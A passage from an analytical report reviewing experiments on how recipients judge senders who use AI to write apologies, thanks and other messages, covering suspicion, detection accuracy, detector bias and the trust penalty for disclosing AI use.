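| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

Ratings fell significantly for thanks and apologies, and rose slightly but not significantly for brags and blames. This favours the weaker-evidence explanation, because a general suspicion of AI users should have lowered all four ratings. The gap between the warmest and coldest message also shrank, from 1.75 points to 0.54.

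The study gives weaker support to the other half of the claim, that AI makes an unkind message seem less cold. With about 35 people in each group, the results for brags and blaming messages are compatible with a rise of more than half a point or a fall of about a third of a point, though they seem to rule out a fall as large as the one for apologies. The brag and the blaming message also scored close to the middle of the scale without any label, so they may not have seemed cold enough for the label to make much difference.

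Signalling theory offers a reason to expect this lopsided result. Many people want to seem sorrier or more grateful than they are, but few want to seem colder, so a blaming message is believable even when it is easy to write. If AI raised the share of warm people who would send a blaming message from 20% to only 25%, the chance that the sender of such a message is warm would rise from 20% to 24%, which would be hard to detect in a study of this size. More recent research from the University of Michigan fits this pattern, finding that people doubt an AI-written message more readily when it is positive than when it is negative (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*).

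Participants who saw the label also explained why they thought John had used AI, and the researchers identified 145 reasons in their answers. Half (73) were that he needed help finding the right words, 30 that the topic was sensitive, and 22 that he was short of time. Eleven were that he was lazy, and only nine that he lacked regard for the other person. Khadpe and colleagues count laziness as a lack of competence, which is debatable when the task is to apologise to a friend. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, which Molnar described for the University of Michigan, people called senders they knew had used AI both "lazy" and "insincere". But even if laziness counts as a lack of warmth, only 20 of the 145 reasons were about John not caring.

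Ratings of his competence did fall with the label, from 4.70 to 4.09 averaged over the four messages. People apparently treat AI use as direct evidence that someone isn't good at expressing himself, though not as evidence that he is cold.

### How much help is too much

Participants who saw Khadpe and colleagues' label had to guess how much AI had contributed. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher (2023) tested whether the amount matters, using three studies of an imagined work conflict in which one person used AI tools to communicate an apology to the other. Participants consistently found the apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the person had chosen to use the tools. It didn't help if the person apologising admitted using them.

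When the person chose only one of three available tools, however, participants found the apology as authentic as one written without AI. Glikson and Asscher suggest that limited use signals that the final wording is closer to what the person originally meant. The explanation from diagnosticity is similar, because a sender who isn't sorry gains little from a tool that leaves most of the work to her. The apologies were imagined, though, and people who say they would forgive a colleague may not do it.

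A survey of 1,158 US professionals found a similar pattern. According to PsyPost, more than 80% considered a supervisor sincere when AI had given only light help with an email, compared with about 40% when the help was heavy. Many were particularly disappointed when AI had written most of a congratulatory message, and some said it felt as if the manager hadn't cared enough to write a personal one. Maya may therefore seem only slightly less sincere if a checker corrects her spelling, but much less sincere if AI writes the whole apology from a one-line request.

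### People who work harder with AI

The argument so far assumes that AI saves effort, but for some writers it doesn't. If Maya writes to Tom in English, her second language, she might spend an hour with a chatbot, asking whether a phrase sounds cold and rejecting one draft after another, while a native speaker could write two careless lines in a minute. Someone anxious about giving offence might do the same as Maya even in their first language. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center makes the related point that writing anything serious with these models takes real effort.

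AI help can also leave a writer's thinking largely intact. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), participants replied to vaccine-sceptical posts, either alone or with one of three kinds of AI help. All three made the tone feel less authentic to the writers, but only those who wrote with the AI without guidance felt the reply reflected their genuine thoughts less well.

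This objection seems right about the writers. A reader would be wrong to conclude from Maya's use of a chatbot alone that she doesn't care. Khadpe and colleagues' participants mostly gave sympathetic reasons for John's AI use, supposing that he was struggling to find words or dealing with a difficult topic.

It does much less to restore the apology's value as evidence, because Tom sees only the finished text and can't tell an hour of work from a one-line request. Sincere writers are therefore trusted less because insincere ones use the same tool. Suppose AI helps so many anxious people that every warm person now apologises, while half of cold people still do. The chance that the sender is warm is then 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%, which is only slightly above 62% and well below the 80% for an unaided apology.

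Second-language writers may face an additional problem when they use machine translation. In *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, Asscher and Glikson asked 284 people about a translation made for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. Participants judged the same translation differently depending on whether they thought a machine or a human had produced it.

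Tom knows Maya, which should protect her. If he is already 95% sure that she is warm, the same calculation gives about 99% after an unaided apology and 97% after an AI-assisted one, so the AI hardly matters. A new colleague doesn't have that protection. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that software could help by showing how long a sender spent on a message or that they struggled to find the right words. This might work for a while, but insincere senders could fake the time by leaving the window open, and many people wouldn't want their friends to see how often they rewrote a text.

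### Effort for its own sake

People may care about AI use even when they know the writer well. Khadpe and colleagues told participants that John was a friend and that their bond had grown strong over time, yet the AI label still lowered his warmth rating by a full point after an apology. Maybe an imaginary friendship doesn't create much trust. Or people may want the effort itself, just as someone may prefer a friend's home-made cake to a better one from a shop.

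An early version of this worry appears in Bernard Shaw's play *Candida*, where a character jokes about a device that could produce romantic letters without effort, then wonders whether they would mean anything (recounted in University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*). Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes research in which people felt less positive about a supportive reply from a human if they believed AI might have helped to write or edit it. The researchers link this to whether people believe someone has invested time and emotional effort.

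In other studies the AI is the speaker, so there is no sender whose feelings the text could misrepresent. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students exchange personal answers with a partner whose replies were prepared in advance. In emotional conversations, students who thought their partner was human felt closer to the partner when the replies came from an AI than when they came from a person. Labelling the partner as AI reduced the closeness but didn't remove it. The effect of labels on perceived empathy is less consistent. Across nine studies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues found that people rated AI-written replies as more empathic when they believed a human had written them. In *Human attribution of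 empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), however, presumed authorship made no difference to some ratings of empathy.

When Tom learns that Maya used AI, he loses some of his evidence that she is sorry and finds out that she may have spent less time on him. The experiments on apologies don't separate these two reasons for caring. Researchers could separate them by giving readers independent evidence of the sender's regret, such as an account from a mutual friend who saw how upset the sender was, before revealing that AI wrote the message. If readers still thought less of the sender, they would be objecting to the missing effort itself.

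## Whether recipients suspect AI, and how often they are right

In the experiments on apologies, readers knew about the AI because the researchers told them. Tom gets just Maya's message, so he can think less of her for using a chatbot only if the possibility occurs to him and seems likely enough to matter. He may also be wrong, since readers can miss AI in a message that a chatbot wrote or feel sure that a chatbot wrote something a friend spent an hour on. Researchers therefore need different measures for whether people think of AI at all, whether they believe a sender used it, and how often they are right.

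### Whether AI comes to mind

For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 US adults in November 2024 to imagine receiving an email from Alex, who was a close friend saying thank you, a stranger applying to be a nanny, an applicant for a data analyst job, or a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each around 230 words long. Neither the recruitment notice nor the instructions mentioned AI.

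One group judged Alex straight after reading the email. The other three first read a short description of AI chatbots. One of these groups then learned that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had generated the whole message and Alex had changed nothing, and the third that it could be either. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings, so that zero is the average for a scenario and one unit is a standard deviation, and combined them into a single score.

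| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the message | 0.39 |
| Nothing about who wrote it | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated the message | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the source liked Alex about as much as people who knew that Alex had written the email (the gap of 0.04 was not significant). If many people in the first group had wondered about AI, their average should have moved part of the way towards −0.94. Raising the possibility of AI use lowered the score by 0.30, although participants learned nothing about what Alex had done. Some of that drop may come from the description of chatbots, which would have been new information to anyone who didn't know how well they write.

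### How likely people think it is

Zhu and Molnar also worked out how strongly the unsure group believed in AI use. They assumed that people who don't know the source average the two impressions they would have if they did know, weighting each by its probability:

I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

Here I_U is the impression under uncertainty, I_H the impression of a sender known to have written the message, and I_AI the impression of one known to have used AI. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the formula can be rearranged to give the belief in AI use:

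p_AI = (I_U − I_H) / (I_AI − I_H) = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.195

The unrounded averages give 19.4%, so participants judged Alex as if there were about a one-in-five chance that a chatbot had written the email. The figure ranged from 14.3% for the cover letter to 23.8% for the nanny's application. For the group with no information, the same formula gives about −3%, which can't be a probability but suggests that AI played no part in their judgment.

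Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that people may not average impressions this way. Wrongly accusing a friend of using a chatbot is arguably worse than believing a friend wrote a chatbot's message, so someone who thinks AI use is quite likely may still give the sender the benefit of the doubt. In that case, the probability people actually assign to AI use would be higher than 19%.

It is also hard to say whether one in five is too trusting, because nobody knows what share of such emails chatbots generate. Zhu and Molnar think it is, partly because 46% of their participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, and the formula concerns a single message. The average participant had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days. The 46% also includes people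 who only edited their own text with AI, whereas the unsure group had to consider whether a chatbot had generated the entire email. On the other hand, a long, polished cover letter is more likely than most messages to come from a chatbot.

The same doubt applies to participants' guesses about other people. On average, they guessed that 32% of Americans use AI for messages at least once a week, below the 38% of the sample who had done so about that often. But people who take online surveys for money may be unusually keen on AI. In the YouGov survey, the weekly figure for any kind of writing was only 16%. Participants' average guess for their own friends, relatives and close colleagues may be more telling, at only 25%. There is no obvious reason for people's friends to use AI less than strangers do, so the lower guess is probably partly wishful thinking.

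### A second experiment, with an apology

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar recruited another 654 US adults to see whether people had become warier as AI grew more familiar. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the new scenarios included a social media post about an internship, a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. People with no information about the source again formed the impression they would have formed of a human writer.

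This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender put in, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Those who knew that a chatbot had generated the text gave lower estimates on all three. Statistically, the differences in estimated effort and accuracy fully accounted for the worse impression that AI users made. This fits the signalling account but doesn't prove it, because participants may have disliked the sender first and then lowered their estimates of effort to match.

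Molnar reports in The Conversation that when nobody mentioned AI, people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more likely than others to suspect that a sender had used it. They were only slightly more forgiving when they learned that a sender had.

### What imagined emails leave out

A real recipient like Tom could be more suspicious than the participants in these experiments. The researchers told participants that Alex had sent the email, and people in such studies generally accept the story they are given. Participants also faced no consequences for misjudging Alex and had no earlier messages to compare, whereas Tom knows how Maya usually types and might notice if her spelling suddenly became perfect. But real recipients could also be less suspicious, since someone skimming forty messages on a phone gives each one less thought than a person paid to evaluate a single email.

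Both experiments are also more than a year old, took place only in the US, and tested only messages that a chatbot had written in full, with no conversation before or after. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, finds more mixed results in studies where people used AI in live exchanges than in studies where they imagined such exchanges.

### Suspicion in live conversations

The best evidence from live exchanges concerns smart replies like those in Gmail. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) paired 438 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had each pair chat for about seven minutes. The pairs had to agree on three changes the site should make to deal with unfairly rejected work (Dolan, 2023, *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy*). The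 researchers randomly chose who would see smart replies, and participants didn't know whether their partner had them. Afterwards, participants learned what smart replies were, guessed how often their partner had used them, and rated the partner.

People's guesses about their partner's use of smart replies were only slightly better than chance. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained about 5% of the variation in suspicion. The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they found that partner and the less close they felt, even after controlling for actual use.

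Actual use had the opposite effect. Hohenstein and colleagues estimated that using more smart replies made partners come across as more cooperative and more likeable. They compared ratings of partners who were randomly assigned the feature with ratings of partners who weren't. Random assignment mattered because friendlier people might be keener to use smart replies, and their friendliness could also raise their ratings. With random assignment, only the feature could explain a difference in ratings. They divided that difference by the number of extra smart replies the feature produced to estimate the effect of using them.

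The result for suspicion has no such safeguard. People who found their partner cold may have decided afterwards that a machine was answering, in which case the dislike caused the suspicion. Whichever came first, many of the partners who were suspected and disliked had done little to deserve it.

Smart replies tend to be cheerful, which may be why using them helped. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, the researchers varied the tone of the suggestions, and negative suggestions led to more negative conversations than positive ones did. But conversations with Google's standard suggestions were not significantly more positive than those without suggestions, so cheerfulness may not be the whole explanation. The benefit of using smart replies is consistent with Röttger and colleagues' finding that unsuspecting readers trusted AI-assisted writers slightly more.

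### How well readers can tell

Early tests suggested that people couldn't tell AI writing from human writing. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Some came from real profiles and some from language models of the time. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

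Readers tended to take first-person writing and talk of family as signs of a human author, although neither helped to distinguish human texts from AI ones. They also tended to take grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, but human texts contained more of them. Jakesch and colleagues then selected AI texts with the features that people associate with human writing. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written.

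AI models have improved, but readers who have seen a lot of AI text seem to be better at detecting it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read 60 articles, half of them by an AI model. The four who rarely or never wrote with AI labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, yet rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The five who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, including some the researchers had paraphrased to disguise them, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. Individually they were less reliable. One caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, because this reader took an informal style as a sign of a human author.

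This result seems to conflict with Zhu and Molnar's finding that heavy AI users are no more suspicious than other people. The difference is probably that Russell and colleagues asked their readers to look for AI. Someone who can recognize a chatbot's prose when asked may still not look for it in a friend's apology. The five freelancers also used AI for work such as editing and copywriting, which presumably teaches people to recognize its prose better than using a chatbot every other day does.

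Expertise in a text's subject doesn't seem to help as much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another, eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not tell AI-written personal statements for fellowship applications from human ones.

Other tests have found that readers do somewhat better than chance. In *A moral Turing test*, people could still detect an AI's moral judgments after researchers made the wording more human. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters mostly failed to tell an AI's choices in economic games from a person's, but did better in nearly all the games when they also saw the written reasons for the choices. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion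 pieces with a chatbot and warned half that detection software would scan the result. When 251 judges compared pairs of these pieces, they picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. The 1,999 comparisons came from only 21 writers, though, so two or three unusually good writers could account for the result.

### Posts that AI has polished

In most of these tests, AI had written the text from scratch, but people more often ask it to improve a draft. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* covers this case. Each of its 214 participants read one original post from before 2020 and AI-refined versions of three other originals. Before the researchers mentioned AI, participants rated the refined posts as almost exactly as trustworthy as the originals, with a difference of 0.016 on a five-point scale. The researchers then asked whether a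 human had written each post without AI. Participants were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time, and said they didn't know 13% of the time.

The researchers describe participants' overall score as close to chance, which seems a little harsh. Participants said AI was involved in 43% of the refined posts and only 22% of the human ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their score was low largely because they tended to assume a human author, although three out of four posts had been through an AI. However, the study used only six original posts, and a different six might have been easier or harder to judge.

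Telling the AI to avoid sounding like AI did not make its use harder to detect. Readers detected AI use in 45% of the posts refined with that instruction, compared with 39% after a plain request to "refine this post". They detected it most often (49%) in posts to which the AI had added an idea that wasn't the human author's. Yet they rated those posts as more trustworthy than posts refined with the plain request.

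### Software, and what a suspicion is worth

Software is now much better than most people at detecting AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared version 4.1 of the Pangram detector, whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, with general-purpose models given only a simple prompt. The test used 36,427 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Tools can now detect AI reliably in long texts, although Zhu and Molnar wrote that none could.

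Personal messages are harder to judge. The documents averaged 751 words, many times the length of Maya's apology, and a short text gives a detector less evidence. Many people also supply the ideas for a message and have AI write or polish the prose. On a smaller sample of writing produced this way, the best models did worse, recognising the AI's part in about 80% of cases. Some of those edits were very light, so a miss is not always a serious mistake.

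How much weight a suspicion deserves depends on false alarms as well as on correct guesses, and on how common AI writing is. Suppose AI had a hand in 20% of the texts someone reads. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that AI was really involved in a text that the reader or the software has flagged:

| Who is judging | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text involved AI |
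|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely write with AI (articles) | 57% | 52% | 22% |
| LinkedIn users (polished posts) | 43% | 22% | 33% |
| People who often write with AI (articles) | 93% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (various documents) | 97% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

If Tom rarely writes with AI himself, he learns almost nothing from his suspicion, because the chance that the message was written with AI was already 20% before he read it. Two out of three of the LinkedIn users' suspicions would be wrong. These rates come from articles and posts, and nobody has measured them for text messages between friends.

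People also rarely find out how good they are at recognising AI text. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reasonably assumes that most have never properly tested this ability. If Tom wrongly decides that a chatbot wrote Maya's apology and says nothing, he will never learn that he was mistaken. People can run a message through a detector, but only if they have already thought of AI.

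### Who gets suspected

Some people may be falsely suspected of using AI more often than others. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed US participants profiles of invented freelance marketers, each with a press release as a writing sample. People wrote all the press releases, but in half of them the researchers reworded three sentences by hand to sound more like AI, for example changing "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers". The names and photographs indicated each freelancer's gender, race or nationality.

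| Freelancer presented as | Suspected of using AI | Comparison group | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 42.2% | Woman | 35.3% |
| White | 40.2% | Black | 37.2% |
| East Asian | 42.0% | White American | 35.1% |

The gap between men and women was statistically significant, but it appeared only for the press releases with AI-like wording. The gap by race was not significant, and the gap by nationality was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. The evidence that some groups attract more suspicion is therefore fairly weak. It is clearest for men, whom the researchers had expected people to associate with technology.

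The link between suspicion and hiring was much stronger. Participants rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 75 out of 100 when they were confident that a person had written the sample, and around 40 when they were confident that AI had. As with smart replies, the cause could run in either direction, since a reader may suspect that AI wrote a press release because they find it dull. Gender, race and nationality made no significant difference to hiring among freelancers who attracted the same level of suspicion, but a group that attracts more suspicion could still lose some work overall.

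AI detectors can also create unfair suspicion, and non-native English speakers may not be the only people they misjudge. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises the same concern about autistic writers. But its experiment used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2, a much older model, so it is weak evidence of how current detectors treat autistic writers.

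### Where people are on their guard

Kadoma and colleagues told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, but no one would normally tell Maya's friends that she might have. Online reviews show how often readers suspect AI without being told it might have been used. Dibia (2026) analysed 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. In 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer alleged that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and no higher than 6% in any other category.

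Books about AI may simply make readers think of AI authorship, but some of them probably were AI-written. Dibia found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing, while others pointed to evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. Gardening books came second, at 5.7%, largely because of clues like these. Dibia studied only critical reviews, so the share of all readers who suspect AI is presumably lower.

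Teachers seem to be the most watchful group. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers regularly used detection software. Molnar, who teaches at a university, told Dolan that in this climate "it's easy for vigilance to slide into full-on paranoia", and pointed to lawsuits by students whom colleges had failed or expelled over suspected AI use. Literary prizes have had similar disputes. Desai and colleagues mention that the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI and was cleared of misconduct.

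The evidence on hiring is less clear. In Katie Couric Media's republished article *Most People Don't Realize*, Molnar says that employers now give cover letters less weight because of AI and rely more on personal recommendations. An employer can do that without suspecting any particular applicant, and it hurts applicants who wrote their own letters as much as those who didn't. Yet in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, participants' implied belief that AI was used was lower for the cover letter than for the other three emails. The participants were ordinary adults imagining themselves as employers, and recruiters who read hundreds of similar letters may well react differently.

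The common factor in these settings could be high stakes, or it could be experience, since teachers and recruiters have had more chances to catch someone using AI. Molnar and his colleagues are now testing both explanations. If experience is what matters, Tom may keep assuming that his friends write their own apologies until he finds out that a chatbot wrote one of them.

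## What admitting AI use does to trust

Maya could tell Tom about the chatbot herself, but he might think less of her for using it. In most experiments on messages between people, recipients who learn that the sender used AI think less of the sender than recipients who read the same words with no mention of AI. Recipients who aren't told about AI tend to assume that the sender wrote the message. This report calls the drop in opinion the disclosure penalty. Its size varies a good deal, and in some studies it disappears. People generally expect the opposite effect, that openness will build trust, and some organisations now require their staff to say when they have used AI.

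### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports the most extensive tests. In 13 experiments, people judged someone who either disclosed using AI for a task or didn't. The tasks included writing, data analysis and art, and the people judged included supervisors, subordinates and professors. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Schilke and Reimann's summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). Participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors.

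Trust fell in all 13 experiments. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports the size of three of these falls. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages are rough because rating scales have no natural zero. The three cases also differ quite a bit from Maya's apology, although another experiment, in which a job applicant admitted using AI for a cover letter, is closer.

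Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when Schilke and Reimann softened the wording to say that the person had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. This is a little surprising, since most people wouldn't mind a spelling checker. Perhaps readers wonder why anyone would announce such minor help, and conclude that the AI did more.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Any credit people got for honesty when they volunteered the information was too small to cancel the penalty. Schilke told Ober that there is a trade-off between the trust people gain by being open and the trust they lose through what they reveal.

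Algorithm aversion, people's general reluctance to rely on algorithms, doesn't seem to fully explain why disclosing AI use lowers trust, according to Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma*. Participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate penalised disclosure less, but they still penalised it.

Trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, and less when the sender admitted it. This gives senders a reason to admit it, though how strong a reason depends on how likely they are to be caught.

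### Breaking a norm or weakening a signal

Schilke and Reimann argue that people who admit to using AI are trusted less because their behavior seems less legitimate, meaning less proper and normal for the situation. People expect human effort in writing and thinking, and the admission draws attention to a departure from that expectation.

A later paper by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three parts. Typicality is whether people normally do the job this way. Commitment is whether the person seems to take the job seriously and put effort into it, and authenticity is whether the person seems sincere and the work reflects their own judgment. The researchers first asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who mentions that she screens job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six thought something about this was inappropriate,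 and the other 54 had no concerns. The objectors' explanations fell roughly under the three headings, but the questions had already defined three matching kinds of legitimacy, so the match is not strong evidence for the three-part division.

In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. This means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw the disclosure would trust him less about 63% of the time. The ratings were consistent with the explanation that AI use seems unusual, which makes the director seem less committed and less authentic, and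 that this lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their design can't establish the order of these steps.

The legitimacy explanation overlaps with the signalling explanation, in which an AI-written message is weaker evidence of how the sender feels, but the two lead to different predictions. If the penalty exists because AI use is unusual, it should fade as AI use becomes normal, and Schilke and Reimann expect that it may. The penalty could last indefinitely if it exists because anyone can now produce a moving apology in a minute, since familiarity with AI doesn't make the apology any harder to produce.

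The evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Khadpe and colleagues found that an AI label made senders seem less warm when they gave thanks or apologised, but not when they bragged or blamed, which fits the signalling explanation better. But disclosure also lowered trust in the sender of a dismissal letter, which is hardly a friendly message. The two studies may have measured different things. Khadpe and colleagues asked about warmth, whereas one of the trust questions in the warehouse study was whether people would give the director a task that mattered to them without being able to monitor him. A boss who seems careless can lose that kind of trust even if he is warm.

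### The purpose of the text and the AI's share

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested how 261 readers in Japan responded to disclosures of different amounts of AI use in different kinds of writing. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 18 texts for six purposes: persuading, interacting with other people, reflecting, describing, exploring ideas and imagining. Each participant read four texts and rated the supposed author of each. The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and highlighted the corresponding sentences. Participants then rated the author again. The analysis used 990 before-and-after comparisons.

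The larger the stated share of AI in a text, the lower readers rated its writer for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Ratings fell most for writers of interpersonal texts (an email to an old friend, a thank-you letter and a note to a friend in hospital) on every measure except competence. On a seven-point scale, their trustworthiness fell about a third of a point more per question than it did for writers of descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry. Their likability fell about half a point more, but their competence fell about a third of a point less. Readers seem to have objected more to the coldness of these letters than to any lack of skill.

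The study included an apology letter, but Nakano and colleagues grouped it with a political speech and a comment on a news article as persuasive writing, so their averages are weak evidence about apologies in particular. The readers' written explanations are more useful. One reader, who believed that AI had contributed only 10% of the apology, doubted its sincerity because the author had used AI "even just a little". Readers commented 82 times that AI was inappropriate for the occasion, and 54 of those comments were about persuasive or interpersonal texts.

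Elsewhere, readers accepted light help more easily. Of the 183 comments that described the AI as an acceptable assistant, 68% were about texts with a stated AI share below half, though such texts received only 45% of the ratings. Readers who reported more skill with AI also marked authors down less, but reported skill mattered less than the purpose of the text.

Participants answered the same questions before and after being told about the AI, which may have encouraged them to change their answers. Their experience was also closer to finding out later than to reading an honest note at the top of a message. But it does resemble Tom's experience if he forgave Maya on Monday and heard about the chatbot on Thursday.

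### Readers who want disclosure and mark it down

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) compared a work email with a social media post. Each of the 547 participants read one text in which someone called JT argued for remote work, learned how JT had produced it, and rated how trustworthy JT seemed from 1 to 7.

| Who wrote the text | Social media post | Work email |
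|---|---|---|
| JT, without AI | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT, with AI help to refine and present the ideas | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI, without JT's help or oversight | 4.15 | 4.11 |

JT's ratings fell sharply in both settings when AI had written everything unsupervised, which is close to the case of Maya's agent. When AI had only helped, they fell by 0.79 points for the social media post and by 0.15 for the work email, a drop that was not statistically significant. Participants also said they would be about as willing to use the information in an AI-assisted text as in one JT had written alone. People may see AI help with a work email as ordinary efficiency but expect others to write their own personal posts.

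Participants then rated the importance of disclosing AI help in general at 5.40 out of 7. On average, they predicted that seeing such a disclosure would hardly affect their view of a text (4.17, where 4 meant no change). Sahebi and colleagues call this a "disclosure paradox" because people want disclosure but penalize it without expecting to.

The paradox seems real but narrower than its name suggests. The prediction was about someone who used AI to help write a text, so the fair comparison is the middle row of the table. There, participants were roughly right about work emails and wrong about social media posts. The researchers, not JT, revealed the AI use after participants had read the text, so JT had no chance to earn credit for honesty. Sahebi and colleagues state that they inferred the paradox by comparing two sets of answers and did not test disclosure directly.

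The participants wrongly thought they wouldn't react to disclosure, but a demand for openness could still make sense even if it leads to lower ratings. Someone might want to know about AI use so they can trust a message less when appropriate, just as a patient might want to know that a drug company paid the doctor.

### Studies that found little or no penalty

The title of Diamond (2024), *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, seems to contradict all of this. Twenty-six volunteers, mostly university students in science and engineering, each read 18 text messages on subjects such as gossip, television and plans to meet. A random third of the messages were labelled as written with AI help, another third as written without it, and the rest had no label. Participants rated each message from 0 to 10 on its tone, its clarity and how well it conveyed the writer's intent.

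Messages with the AI note averaged 0.06 points lower on tone, 0.33 lower on clarity and 0.29 lower on intent than those with the "no AI" note, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The title is still too strong, because the margins of error allow a fall in clarity of as much as 0.84 points and Diamond accepts that a larger study might find an effect.

More importantly, Diamond didn't ask about trust. A request for a film recommendation is equally clear whoever wrote it, so a reader has no reason to change that rating, but might still feel differently about a friend who needed a chatbot to ask. The result is encouraging for anxious people who want help with routine messages, the use Diamond had in mind, but it doesn't show that using AI to write an apology would be safe.

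A larger German study had a similar result. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 adults a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. About half also saw a note below the text stating that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Participants rated the text's trustworthiness at an average of 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, which was not a significant difference.

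Many readers seem to have missed the note. When the researchers later asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it, 159 of the 383 people who had received the note (41.5%) said yes, and 135 (35%) correctly named AI. If the note affected only that 35%, the average would understate the penalty among them. A penalty of about 0.4 standard deviations in that group would produce the observed overall difference of 0.14 (0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14). That would be close to the 0.46 in the warehouse experiment.

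This calculation shows only that the study can't rule out a penalty. König and colleagues also looked separately at people who were aware of the source and found no significant effect on trustworthiness. These readers were less willing to share the information than unaware readers (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7), but they also tended to have more education and know more about nutrition, which might account for the difference. After reading, participants drafted a WhatsApp message to a friend about what they had learned. Only 17 of the 569 messages mentioned AI, so a label can easily disappear when people repeat what they have read.

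Readers can miss even a direct statement that AI was used. In the study by Sahebi and colleagues, 18% of those who read that AI had helped JT couldn't correctly say who wrote the text when asked immediately afterwards. Nearly all of this 18% said a human had written it. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, but including them gave similar results.

### Labels on news

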